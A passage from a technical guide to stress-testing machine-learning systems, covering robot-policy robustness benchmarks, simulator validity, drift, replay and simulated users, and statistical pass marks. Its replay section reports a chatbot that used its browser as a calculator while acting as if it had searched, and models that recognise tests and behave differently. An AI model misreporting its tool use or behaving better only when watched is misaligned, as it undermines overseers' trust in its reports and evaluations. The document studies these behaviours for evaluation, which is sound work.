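The gap is zero when the combined rate equals the proportional prediction, and negative when the combined rate is lower. In the forklift example, the gap is (0.70 × 0.96 − 0.91 × 0.90) / 3.47², or about −0.012. This number is hard to interpret, so a team may prefer to report the expected rate of 85% and the measured rate of 70%.

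The researchers measured this for OpenVLA-OFT with six of the factors, using 2,000 trials for each single change and each pair. They left out reworded instructions because the model's good score on them was misleading. The gaps were consistently negative. If some tasks were hard under any change, the combined rate would tend to be higher than predicted, because the same tasks would fail both times. The negative gaps are therefore good evidence that the changes interact. But they come from one model in one simulator, and other models may do badly on different pairs.

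Tests that change one condition at a time overestimate how well a product will perform when several conditions are bad at once. A model that passes at 60 lux and passes with a smeared lens may still fail when the two are combined.

### Training on altered scenes

When a stress test reveals a weakness, the obvious remedy is to train the model on similar changes. Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 successful demonstrations in altered scenes and used them to further train a version of OpenVLA-OFT. They then tested it on the full LIBERO-Plus collection of 10,030 altered tasks.

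| Factor | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Image noise | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| Object layout | 68.7% | 77.6% |
| Robot's starting position | 21.7% | 30.3% |
| Instruction | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% |
| Light | 92.7% | 94.9% |
| All tasks | 67.9% | 79.5% |

This pattern follows from how the new training data was made, which was by replaying the movements from the original LIBERO demonstrations in the altered scenes and keeping the attempts that succeeded. A recorded movement still works if the camera has moved or the wall is a different colour, but it usually fails if the arm starts somewhere else or the target has moved. The new data therefore contained no new starting positions or moved targets, and the model remained poor at handling new starting positions.

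The large gain on camera changes is also easier to achieve than it looks, because the training viewpoints differed from the test viewpoints by only 5°. Mintun and colleagues found that augmentation helps most when the test resembles the training alterations. The gain shows that the model can learn to handle a range of viewpoints, which is useful if the team knows the range, but it is weak evidence about viewpoints outside that range.

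*An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) reports a similar limit in a newer model, PatchWAM, which scored 80.2% overall when trained on the original demonstrations and 91.8% when trained on altered scenes. With the altered scenes, it reached 97.9% under both camera changes and image noise, but the paper notes that robustness to visual changes doesn't necessarily extend to changes in the robot's starting position. To fix that weakness, a team has to collect or generate demonstrations with different movements.

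Training on the altered scenes also uses up the test, so the team should keep some factors out of training for the final measurement.

### Scores in late 2026

Models have improved a good deal since the first LIBERO-Plus results, in which the best score without training on altered scenes was 69.6%. The highest scores reported in the autumn of 2026 are well above 80%. *Flex-π* (2026) reports that a rival model scored 78.3%, 10.3 points below its own, which implies a score of about 88.6% for Flex-π. The table compares four other models that were not trained on the altered scenes.

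| Model | Unchanged LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 85.7% |
| MachEmbodied-U0 | 99.0% | 82.5% |
| PatchWAM | 98.4% | 80.2% |
| ABot-M0 | 96.75% | 80.0% |

The figures for π0.5, the model that Black and colleagues tested in unfamiliar homes, come from *ΔWAM*. Those for the second and fourth models come from *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) and *RoboSeed* (2026).

The unchanged tasks have become too easy to separate good models. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, all six models scored between 96.5% and 98.1% on them, and several of the differences were smaller than the variation between repeated runs of one model. The altered tasks still separate good models. *Faster-WAM* (2026) compares two models built on the same pretrained video network that perform about equally well on unchanged tasks but scored 78.3% and 51.5% on the altered tasks in LIBERO-Plus.

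Many models now handle changes in lighting best but still struggle with changes in viewpoint and starting position. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads*, report scores of 98.3% under changed lighting, 69.7% under camera changes and 66.0% from new starting positions. MachEmbodied-U0 is also weak on camera changes and new starting positions. But the model in *ΔWAM* scored 96.2% from new starting positions and only 58.4% with altered object layouts, so a team still has to check each factor.

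Overall scores also need checking. *ΔWAM* reports 87.8% overall, but its seven factor scores average about 83%, with or without weighting by number of tasks. Weighting by number of tasks reproduces the published total for π0.5 almost exactly.

Comparisons are also difficult because papers use different sets of tasks. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, report 81.1% for their best model on a sample of 1,506 tasks. That is roughly 200 tasks per factor, so chance alone could easily move a factor score by several points.

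Fei and colleagues began with 14,000 altered tasks and removed those that all or most of their baseline models could solve, along with some others to balance the collection. All these scores therefore measure success on the harder tasks. A model that scored 80% would score about 86% on the original 14,000 if it solved all the tasks they removed.

Developers now also use LIBERO-Plus to make design decisions. *ΔWAM*, for example, compares three settings of its method, which scored 79.0%, 85.1% and 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, and adopts the best one. This is tuning on the test set, so the final score is somewhat inflated.

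### Whether simulated tests predict real behaviour

A simulator can run 10,030 altered tasks, which would take a very long time on a real robot. The results are useful only if models that do better in the simulator also do better in reality. Developers of self-driving cars commonly test in simulation before they use real roads, but a robot arm is harder to simulate in one respect, because it constantly touches and moves things.

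Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, built a set of simulated tests called SIMPLER to study this. They took policies trained on real data and tested them in a simulator. They argue that the simulator only has to be realistic enough to rank the policies correctly, so it need not copy the real room exactly.

The researchers worked on two sources of error in the simulation, the arm's movement and the images. They calibrated the simulated arm by replaying recorded commands and adjusting the stiffness and damping of its joints. To make the images look right, they placed the simulated scene in front of a photograph of the real background and copied object surfaces from photographs.

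The usual measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when real and simulated success rates lie on a rising straight line. Li and colleagues point out two problems with it. It penalises a simulator that ranks policies correctly but not in a straight line, and it changes a great deal with small errors when all the policies are about equally good. A rank correlation solves the first problem but treats every wrong order as equally serious. They therefore add a measure called the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV):

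violation(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order, otherwise 0
MMRV = average over all policies i of the largest violation(i, j)

Here Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i. An invented example shows the difference:

| Policy | Real robot | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 75% | 65% | 15% |
| C | 30% | 20% | 40% |

Each simulator ranks one pair in the wrong order, so both have the same rank correlation. Simulator 1 swaps A and B, whose actual success rates differ by only five points. Its MMRV is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0) / 3, or about 0.03. Simulator 2 swaps B and C, which differ by 45 points. Its MMRV is (0 + 0.45 + 0.45) / 3, or 0.30. A team that used Simulator 2 could release C instead of B. Neither simulator predicts the actual success rates well, but that matters less if the team only wants to know which version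 is better.

Li and colleagues compared several openly available policies on two types of robot in about 1,500 test runs and found that simulated performance correlated strongly with real performance. The simulator also reproduced the policies' sensitivity to various distribution shifts, which is the most relevant finding for stress tests. The researchers still describe simulation as an imperfect substitute for real tests and don't propose replacing them.

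Their result applies to a simulator that they had carefully matched to two real set-ups. LIBERO-Plus alters scenes from an existing simulated collection, so its scores may not predict real performance as well. A strong correlation is also easier to find among policies of very different ability than among the more similar candidates a team usually chooses between.

Results from 2026 are mixed and cover very few models. *StarVLA-α* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares one general-purpose version of its model with π0.5. The StarVLA-α model had higher scores on all three reported SIMPLER simulator tests (65.2% against 46.9%, 69.8% against 68.4% and 74.3% against 72.7%) and did better by 20% on a public test with real robots. The ranking was therefore the same in simulation and on real robots, but with only one pair of models, this could be chance.

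The real-robot experiments in *ΔWAM* suggest the opposite. In LIBERO-Plus, π0.5 succeeded 96.9% of the time under changed light, the same as on unchanged tasks, and 94.6% of the time with new backgrounds. The researchers then trained both π0.5 and their own model for a real task, moving ingredients in a given order with a robot hand. The table gives average progress through the task, from 0 to 1.

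| Condition | π0.5 | ΔWAM |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Red light | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Green light | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| New table surface | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Changes in lighting hardly affected π0.5 in simulation, but it almost stopped working under a green lamp, while ΔWAM, which had scored lower on lighting in simulation, kept working. There were only three trials in each condition, the task was different, and the paper's purpose was to promote ΔWAM. Still, the drop for π0.5 is large enough to show that passing a test in one simulator doesn't establish how a model will behave after further training on another task.

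A team can measure the agreement for its own system. The forklift company could take five versions of its model, including some it knows to be poor, and test each in the simulator and in a closed aisle with a dummy in place of a person, at normal light, at 60 lux and with a smeared lens. It should calculate the MMRV separately for each condition, because a simulator may reproduce dim light well but a dirty lens badly. The company can do most of its searching for failures in simulation under the conditions where the simulated and real rankings of the models agree, but it has to test the other conditions in a real aisle.

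## Stress tests for changing users and traffic

The forklift company can test for poor light by dimming the lamps in an aisle. Changes in who uses a product and what they ask of it are harder to test for, because the future users haven't arrived. A team can start with two simple tests that need only data it already has. It can train a model on earlier months and test it on later ones, and it can recalculate its test results for a different mix of users. More elaborate tests run the new model on recorded traffic or on simulated users.

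### Training on past months and testing on later ones

In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) applied the first test to six tasks. For each task, they chose a date, trained a model on earlier data and tested it on later data. They also held out a tenth or a fifth of the examples from each training period to measure performance on familiar years. The table gives the results of ordinary training.

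| Task | Years covered | Familiar years | Later years | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from school portraits | 1930–2013 | 98.0% | 79.5% | 18.5 |
| Land use from satellite images | 2002–2017 | 58.1% | 54.1% | 4.0 |
| Patient's return to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2019 | 73.0% | 61.3% | 11.7 |
| Patient's death in hospital (AUC) | 2008–2019 | 90.9 | 72.9 | 18.0 |
| Topic of a news article from its headline | 2012–2018 | 79.4% | 70.4% | 9.0 |
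| Field of a research paper from its title | 2007–2022 | 53.8% | 45.9% | 7.8 |

The falls average 11.5 points, although the paper's abstract gives an average drop of 20%. A random split would have hidden them.

Performance declined over time on the satellite and hospital tasks, but the portrait models did better on photographs from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986. Because performance doesn't always decline steadily, Yao and colleagues report the worst period as well as the average. For the portraits, performance was 63.1% in the worst period and 79.5% on average.

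None of the other training methods tested was consistently better than ordinary training. One of them trains the model on each period in turn, ending with the most recent. It raised accuracy on paper titles from 45.9% to 50.3% but lowered it on satellite images from 54.1% to 44.3%.

A team can set up such a test by copying the layout in *Drift Happens* (2026), which splits each period's data into 70% for training and 30% for testing. The paper tests a model on the 30% from the periods the model trained on, as a reference point, and on all the data from later periods.

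A fall in performance in later months may also mean that the task has become harder. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) raises this objection to Wild-Time, because the classes in some data overlap more over the years. A team can check for this by training a second model with some of the later data, as Koh and colleagues did for wheat fields.

Test scores also go out of date. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, ran 19 openly available language models on 12 datasets of dated examples and predicted each model's score in the next period from its earlier scores. Using only the latest score, instead of the average of all past ones, cut the prediction error by about a third for yearly scores and a fifth for monthly ones. Whether scores rose or fell over time depended on the task. Two versions of GPT-5.6 did worse on more recent scientific citations but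 better on more recent news questions.

An online shop should look at last month's accuracy separately, not just as part of a three-year average. Seasonal changes are an exception, since last December may be a better guide to this December than October is.

### Reweighting groups to imitate a new mix of users

The second cheap test needs no new training. The team measures the error rate of each group of users, then calculates what the overall error would be if the groups had different sizes:

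overall error = sum over groups of (group's share × group's error rate)

Suppose a customer-service program makes errors for 4% of regular users and 12% of new users, and the company is about to start a large advertising campaign.

| Situation | Regular users | New users | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 80% of users, 4% error | 20% of users, 12% error | 5.6% |
| Forecast for the campaign | 40% of users, 4% error | 60% of users, 12% error | 8.8% |
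| Campaign, if new users also behave differently | 40% of users, 4% error | 60% of users, 20% error | 13.6% |

The forecast of 8.8% assumes that the error rate within each group stays the same, but in the last row it changes. The campaign might attract people who write in slang or ask about products that earlier customers ignored, or the right answers might change (concept shift). Reweighting doesn't predict the extra 4.8 points because the old test data don't include the new behaviour.

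To check the forecast, the team can calculate the error rate for new users in each past month. The forecast is fairly credible if that rate has stayed between 11% and 13%, but little more than a guess if it has moved between 8% and 20%. Dividing new users by country or device can also help if the campaign will mainly change that mix.

Reweighting also makes the result less precise. With 800 regular and 200 new users in the test set, the 95% margin of error is about 1.4 points either way for today's mix and about 2.8 points for the new one, because more of the result depends on the 200 new users. The company should test the model on more new users before it relies on the forecast.

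### Running a new model on old conversations

In replay, developers test a candidate model on real inputs, so they don't have to guess what users might write. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI uses replay to forecast how often a new chatbot will misbehave. They studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. Their method, which they call deployment simulation, has five steps.

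1. Take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations, after removing identifying information. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Use automated auditing to search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Count how often each known kind occurs, using another language model as a grader with fixed instructions. The resulting rate is the forecast.
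5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content, false claims about the results of software tools, and invented facts. All were rare. In real conversations with GPT-5.4, the rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies.

The study used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and it excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files. Its forecasts therefore apply best to the kinds of traffic it included.

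### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One is OpenAI's existing test of "challenging prompts", real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. The other is to assume that each kind of misbehaviour will be as common as it was with the previous model.

The simulation did well at predicting whether misbehaviour would become more or less common. There were only 13 cases, across three releases, where both methods applied and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), and challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses for challenging prompts were ties on extremist content, where both the old and the new model had scored 0.0%. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and challenging prompts in 16.

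The predicted and real rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of misbehaviour type and model release. A high correlation is easy to get here because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. The published figures for GPT-5.4 imply a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating the rates of its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

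A more direct comparison for GPT-5.4 also found that the simulation was no more accurate on average than assuming the previous rates would hold (p = 0.66). The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. These included 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only 3 of the other 9. The simulation is therefore most useful for rates that are about to change, but a team doesn't know before release which ones will.

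The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Using GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been off by a factor of about three. Most forecasts were much closer, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 across the releases.

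Calculator hacking was a new misbehaviour that first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers' audit found it when they later simulated that release. They know of no other new misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, so the only evidence of what the audit can catch is this one behaviour, which was fairly common.

Williams and colleagues filed one set of forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved their software and filed a second set after the release but before looking at the results. Neither set was significantly better than assuming that the previous rates would continue, and the first was not significantly better than challenging prompts either (p = 0.13). In the final comparison, the simulation did better than challenging prompts (p = 0.047), but that comparison includes corrections that the researchers made after seeing the results.

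### Unfaithful tools and changed prompts

A replay forecast can be wrong because the new model's users write different prompts, or because the test software behaves differently from the real product. To separate these two causes, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then reran the simulation on its users' prompts.

Suppose the forecast from old prompts is 10 cases per 100,000 replies, a simulation with new prompts gives 20, and the real rate is 60. The changed prompts account for a factor of two and the test software for a factor of three, so the forecast is too low by a factor of six. If the real rate had been 10, the two errors would have cancelled out and the forecast would have matched it.

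For GPT-5.4, most of the large errors came from the test software. With a perfect copy of the production system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Part of the problem is that tools such as web search may return different results in a test, but the researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software than ChatGPT uses to serve its users. They have since fixed this mismatch.

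Tools are a bigger problem for coding agents, which may call them hundreds of times in one task to read files, run programs or send network requests. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model generate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions from OpenAI employees.

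They then gave a judge model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. When the tool simulator had the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Changed prompts mattered less in this study, but the releases were closely related. The researchers warn that their results don't show how well the method would work after a sudden jump in a model's capabilities. Older prompts seem to make the forecasts worse. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations, though WildChat's users may also differ in other ways. Outside researchers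 can still use WildChat when they have no access to a company's records.

### Whether the model can tell it is being tested

A language model may behave better when it recognises a test, which would make the results too optimistic. Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable different tests were by giving complete conversations to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asking whether each conversation came from real use or a test.

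OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 98.9% or more for traditional tests, such as exam questions and set programming tasks. The model's written reasoning mentioned oversight in 0.12% of real conversations, but in 62% to 76% of conversations from tests designed to provoke scheming or cheating. Good behaviour in an obvious test may not carry over to ordinary use, so replay has an advantage even where its forecasts are no better than last month's rates.

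Traditional tests are still necessary for rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect deployment simulation to measure anything that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

### Why replay cannot show how users react

Users in recorded conversations were responding to the old model. Suppose a customer writes "My parcel hasn't arrived", the old model asks for the order number, and the customer supplies it. A new model might find the order without asking and offer a refund. The recording contains the order number but not the customer's answer to that offer, so the replay has to stop after the new model's first reply.

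The forklift company has the same problem. It can replay old footage to check whether a new model detects a worker in the lane, but the footage shows only what the worker did when the old model braked. If the new model brakes half a second later, the worker might jump back.

A new model can also change what people ask for. If it is better at programming, users may bring it harder programming problems, and some people who had given up on the old model may return. Recordings made before the release don't contain those requests, so a team needs either real or simulated users to study how people react. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns of conversation in early experiments, but this didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts.

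### Simulated customers at Nubank

In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) tested customer-service agents at the digital bank Nubank on simulated customers. The agents are language models that answer questions about bank cards and use software tools, for example to check a delivery or order a replacement. Guardrails AI makes the simulator, Snowglobe. Two of the paper's sixteen authors work there and the rest at Nubank, so both companies had an interest in a good result.

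Snowglobe starts from a description of the agent and its tools, and can also learn from past conversations. It generates simulated customers with different problems and ways of writing, and each customer responds to the agent's last message. The agent runs in a staging environment. When it calls a tool that could read or change customer records, the simulator intercepts the call and returns a made-up result that fits the conversation.

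The researchers tested the simulator on four versions of an agent that Nubank had already deployed. For each version, they compared 1,000 real conversations with 250 simulated ones, using a language model to judge five kinds of failure. They also built a simpler simulator by giving a language model written instructions. The table gives the average failure rates.

| Version | Real customers | Snowglobe | Simpler simulator |
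|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% | 45.3% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% | 43.2% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% | 37.9% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% | 45.7% |

Snowglobe identified the best and worst versions but reversed the other two. Its scores correlated with the real results at 0.74 (Pearson) and 0.67 (Kendall rank correlation). The simpler simulator rated the best version worst. Four versions are too few to establish much, since one random ordering in six would match the real ranking at least as well as Snowglobe did. Snowglobe also exaggerated the difference between versions 1 and 2, which was about 3 points with real customers and 22 points in simulation.

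The simulated customers wrote a median of 111 words per conversation, compared with 19 for real customers, and took a median of six turns instead of three. An agent that handles long explanations well could therefore pass the simulation and still fail with a customer who types only "card?". Seven specialists who read 100 transcripts correctly identified 42 of the 50 real conversations and 35 of the 50 simulated ones.

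Nubank then used the simulator to choose among five versions of a broader agent that would replace the first one. The developers compared how often each version transferred a customer to a human unnecessarily. The rates ranged from 16.0% to 34.0%, and the starting version's rate was 22.4%.

In a live A/B test, the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a human was 4.9 percentage points higher with the new agent than with the old one. Customer satisfaction, measured as the share of customers who would recommend the service minus the share who would criticise it, was 36.7 points higher. The simulator's contribution is unknown because the test compared the new agent with the old, narrower one, not with a version of the new agent developed without simulation.

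Later, the developers tested 29 configurations of openly available models in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. They chose a version of Qwen3.5, although it failed to retrieve necessary information in 35.2% of simulated conversations, compared with 2.4% for the model Nubank was using. The developers found this weakness before any customer encountered it and reduced it by revising the model's instructions. In a second live test, Qwen3.5 raised the share of sessions completed without a human by 8.8 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction.

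This is good evidence that the simulation led to a useful candidate. The paper gives no live results for the candidates the simulation rejected, so we can't tell how many of them were good.

Alcobaça and colleagues also report that development became 4.8 times faster, from 21.2 days per version to 4.4. The two figures come from different agents, and the second agent could build on the first, so simulation may not account for all of the speedup.

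Testing an agent with simulated tool results can reveal that it calls the wrong tool or misreads the answer, but it doesn't test the real backend, including its delays, its stored records and the lasting effects of each action. For example, an agent might order a replacement card, wait too long for the server to reply, and order another. A simulated tool that always answers immediately would never trigger this mistake. The team could find it by connecting the agent to a staging copy of the card system and deliberately slowing it down.

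### Simulated users for recommendation services

In a recommendation service, users' reactions also become training data. Suppose a shop sells two equally good kettles and, by chance, the first has 52 clicks and the second 48, so a new model puts the first one on top. If customers give three-quarters of their clicks to the top item, the next 100 clicks split 75 to 25. The log now shows 127 clicks against 73, and a model trained on it will favour the first kettle more strongly. Replaying the original log would not reveal this, because the click counts in it would still be 52 and 48.

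A simulator can reproduce the loop if simulated users' choices feed back into the model. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) describes one such simulator, RecLoop. In each cycle, the recommender shows some items to every simulated user. A language model plays each user and picks one item based on that user's profile and a memory of earlier choices. RecLoop adds these choices to the training data and retrains the recommender before the next cycle. The researchers built it to study whether recommendations become narrower over time.

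*Synthetic Data-Based Simulators for Recommender Systems* (2022) describes simulators in which satisfied users return more often, disappointed users leave, and tastes drift. Each added effect could make a simulator more accurate but harder to tune, and the survey notes a lack of systematic work on tuning. Developers can also use simulators to change conditions they can't control in real life. *Simulations in Recommender Systems* (2021) suggests varying how long feedback takes to arrive. For a shop, that could mean testing a model that learns about returned goods only weeks after the sale.

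YouTube Music asks new users to choose artists they like. In *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024) simulated these users to compare ways of selecting which artists to show. A live test is particularly risky here because people sign up only once and a bad first experience may drive them away.

Hsu and colleagues inferred real users' tastes from their listening in the weeks after they signed up, then trained a neural network to generate new users with similar tastes. At each step, the service shows an artist, and the simulated user selects or skips it and decides whether to continue. They trained the user models on data from several earlier selection methods, because users who had seen only one method would give little information about responses to another. They also connected the simulated users to YouTube Music's production software, so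 that the test included the other components that affect what a user sees.

Hsu and colleagues, who work for Google and YouTube, report that the simulation reliably predicted how new methods performed on important measures with live users. The simulated interaction is a single short session. Predicting how a shop's customers will behave after months of recommendations is harder.

In *UserArena*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested simulators on longer shopping histories, using 64,729 sessions by 11,010 people on a large Asian shopping platform. They distinguish two kinds of test. In a replay test, the simulator is given the page that a real shopper saw at each step and predicts that shopper's next action. In a free-running test, the simulator's own actions determine which page comes next. Early mistakes can then lead it further and further from what a real shopper would do, so a simulator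 that passes the replay test may still fail the free-running one.

They also checked whether simulated shoppers would reproduce the result of one live A/B test between two recommendation methods. Among the simulators compared, the one trained with their own method came closest to the real effect. The test covered only one pair of methods, so it doesn't show whether that simulator would do as well on other pairs.

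The simulated page may be one source of error. *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (2026) notes that many simulators give their users plain text, whereas real customers see pictures and layouts. The paper introduces simulated users that look at an interface and move between its pages. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) finds simulation useful for catching problems and identifying good candidates, but notes that success in a simulator doesn't establish success with real users.

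A team can also test a recommender with deliberately unrealistic simulated users. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) argues that simulating realistic users is at least as hard as building a good recommender, and proposes using simple users to probe extreme cases instead. The shop could simulate one customer who always clicks the top item, one who buys only gifts and one who never clicks anything, then retrain the model on their behaviour for ten cycles. If the first customer eventually sees only kettles, the developers have found a feedback loop without predicting how many real customers behave that way.

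## Setting pass marks and acting on a failed test

Before running a stress test, a team should write down the scores its model must reach to be released. Otherwise, a team that sees its model score 78% in dim light a week before launch will be tempted to decide that 78% is enough. The team should also choose its accuracy metric in advance, because a model may look more robust under one metric than under another, as Nolte, Rateike and Finck point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

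### Floors, limits and weights

For each important condition, the team sets the lowest success rate it will accept and the largest drop it will accept from the rate in normal conditions. It also estimates how often each condition occurs so that it can calculate a weighted average success rate.

The floor on accuracy and the limit on the drop catch different problems. A model that scores 80% in normal light and 79% in dim light hardly drops, but it is poor in both. A model that drops from 99% to 91% clears a floor of 90%, but the steep drop suggests that a slightly darker aisle could cause many more failures. A limit on the drop should never be the only test, because a team can meet it by making the model worse in normal conditions. Adversarial training reduced the drop in this way in experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues.

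The forklift company's marks and results might look like this (the numbers are invented, and a real safety system would need much higher ones):

| Condition | Share of use | Floor | Largest drop allowed | People detected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 lux, clean lens | 85% | 95% | – | 97% | Pass |
| Smeared lens | 6% | 90% | 6 points | 93% | Pass |
| Displaced camera | 4% | 90% | 6 points | 92% | Pass |
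| 60 lux | 5% | 90% | 6 points | 78% | Fail |

The weighted average is 0.85 × 97 + 0.06 × 93 + 0.04 × 92 + 0.05 × 78, or 95.6%. If the company had required only an average of 95%, the model would have passed, even though it misses 22% of people at 60 lux. Dim light makes up 5% of use but accounts for a quarter of the missed people.

The average also depends on how often each condition occurs at a customer's site, but the floors are the same at every site. At a site where 60 lux accounts for 40% of use and normal light for 50%, the same model would average 89%.

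The company can choose a floor by working out how many misses it would permit. If 100 people a year step into the lane at 60 lux, a floor of 90% permits about ten misses a year. Another safeguard, such as a bumper that cuts the motor, then has to protect those people.

### How many runs a pass requires

A measured rate is an estimate, so the team also has to decide how much evidence a pass requires. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses a standard formula, the Wilson interval, to show how little ten runs establish. If p is the measured success rate and n the number of runs, the ends of the 95% interval are

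[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Successes | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
| 92 of 100 | 85.0% to 95.9% |
| 920 of 1,000 | 90.2% to 93.5% |

Where a failure could injure someone, the safest rule is to pass the model only if the whole confidence interval lies above the floor. With a floor of 90%, a score of 92% would pass on 1,000 runs but not on 100. *RoboLab* (2026), a collection of simulated robot tests, recommends at least 100 runs per task for drawing conclusions about individual tasks. Near a success rate of 50%, increasing the number of runs from ten to 100 cuts the margin of error from about 30 percentage points either way to about 10.

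A model can pass every run of a test and still have a nonzero failure rate. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. After 300 failure-free runs, the true failure rate could still be 1%. At that rate, a fleet of forklifts that meets 50 people a day would fail once every two days on average. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 failure-free runs.

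The team should fix the number of runs in advance. Suppose it plans 300 runs, sees one failure and carries on to 475, because one failure in 475 runs also gives an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. The model now has two ways to pass, so a model that fails 1% of runs will pass the test about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Sequential tests correct for this repeated checking. *Physical AI* (2026) describes one that compares robot policies, can stop early and uses up to 32% fewer trials at the same error rates.

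### Comparing two versions

After a repair, the team will want to know whether the new version is better than the old one. If their true success rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of runs needed for each version is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 comes from accepting a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none and requiring an 80% chance of finding a real one (the test's power). For rates of 90% and 85%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 680 runs per version. Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many runs.

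Robotics teams often run far fewer trials. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) analyzes a comparison in which one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 trials and another in 11 of 17. The gap is almost 19 percentage points, but there was still an 11% chance that the second policy was better.

Testing both versions on the same clips usually takes fewer runs, because clips on which they agree don't help show which is better. Suppose the new version alone is right on 7% of clips and the old version alone on 2%. The company then needs 7.85 × 0.09 / 0.05², or about 280 clips, instead of 680 for each version. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives a requirement of 57 matched pairs for a difference of 20 points, though the number depends on how often the two versions disagree.

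### Runs in the same scene

All these calculations assume that the runs are independent. Ten runs in one aisle share the same lamp, shelves and camera mounting, so if the model fails in one, it will probably fail in several. *Physical AI* adds that robot trials can be correlated because they share an operator or follow one another without a break.

A common approximation for the equivalent number of independent runs is the total number of runs divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scene and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same scene. With 30 scenes, ten runs in each and a correlation of 0.3, the company's 300 runs are equivalent to about 81 independent runs. If none of them fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3.7%, not 1%. If all ten runs in each scene gave the same result, the 300 runs would be equivalent to only 30, and the bound would be about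 10%.

The right unit to count is therefore the one the claim is about. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) calculates its intervals over independently sampled environments. The forklift company kept two whole warehouses for its final test. Even if the model works well in both, the 95% upper bound on the share of new warehouses where it would do badly is 78%, however many clips the company records in those two. The company can't reasonably hold out 300 warehouses, but it can run a short test at each customer's site before switching the system on.

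### Chance failures

A suite that tests seven factors at five severities each contains 35 tests. Suppose a model is good enough in every condition but still has a 5% chance of failing each test. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false failure is 1 − 0.95³⁵, or about 83%. False failures are even more common under the strict rule above if the model is only slightly better than the floor.

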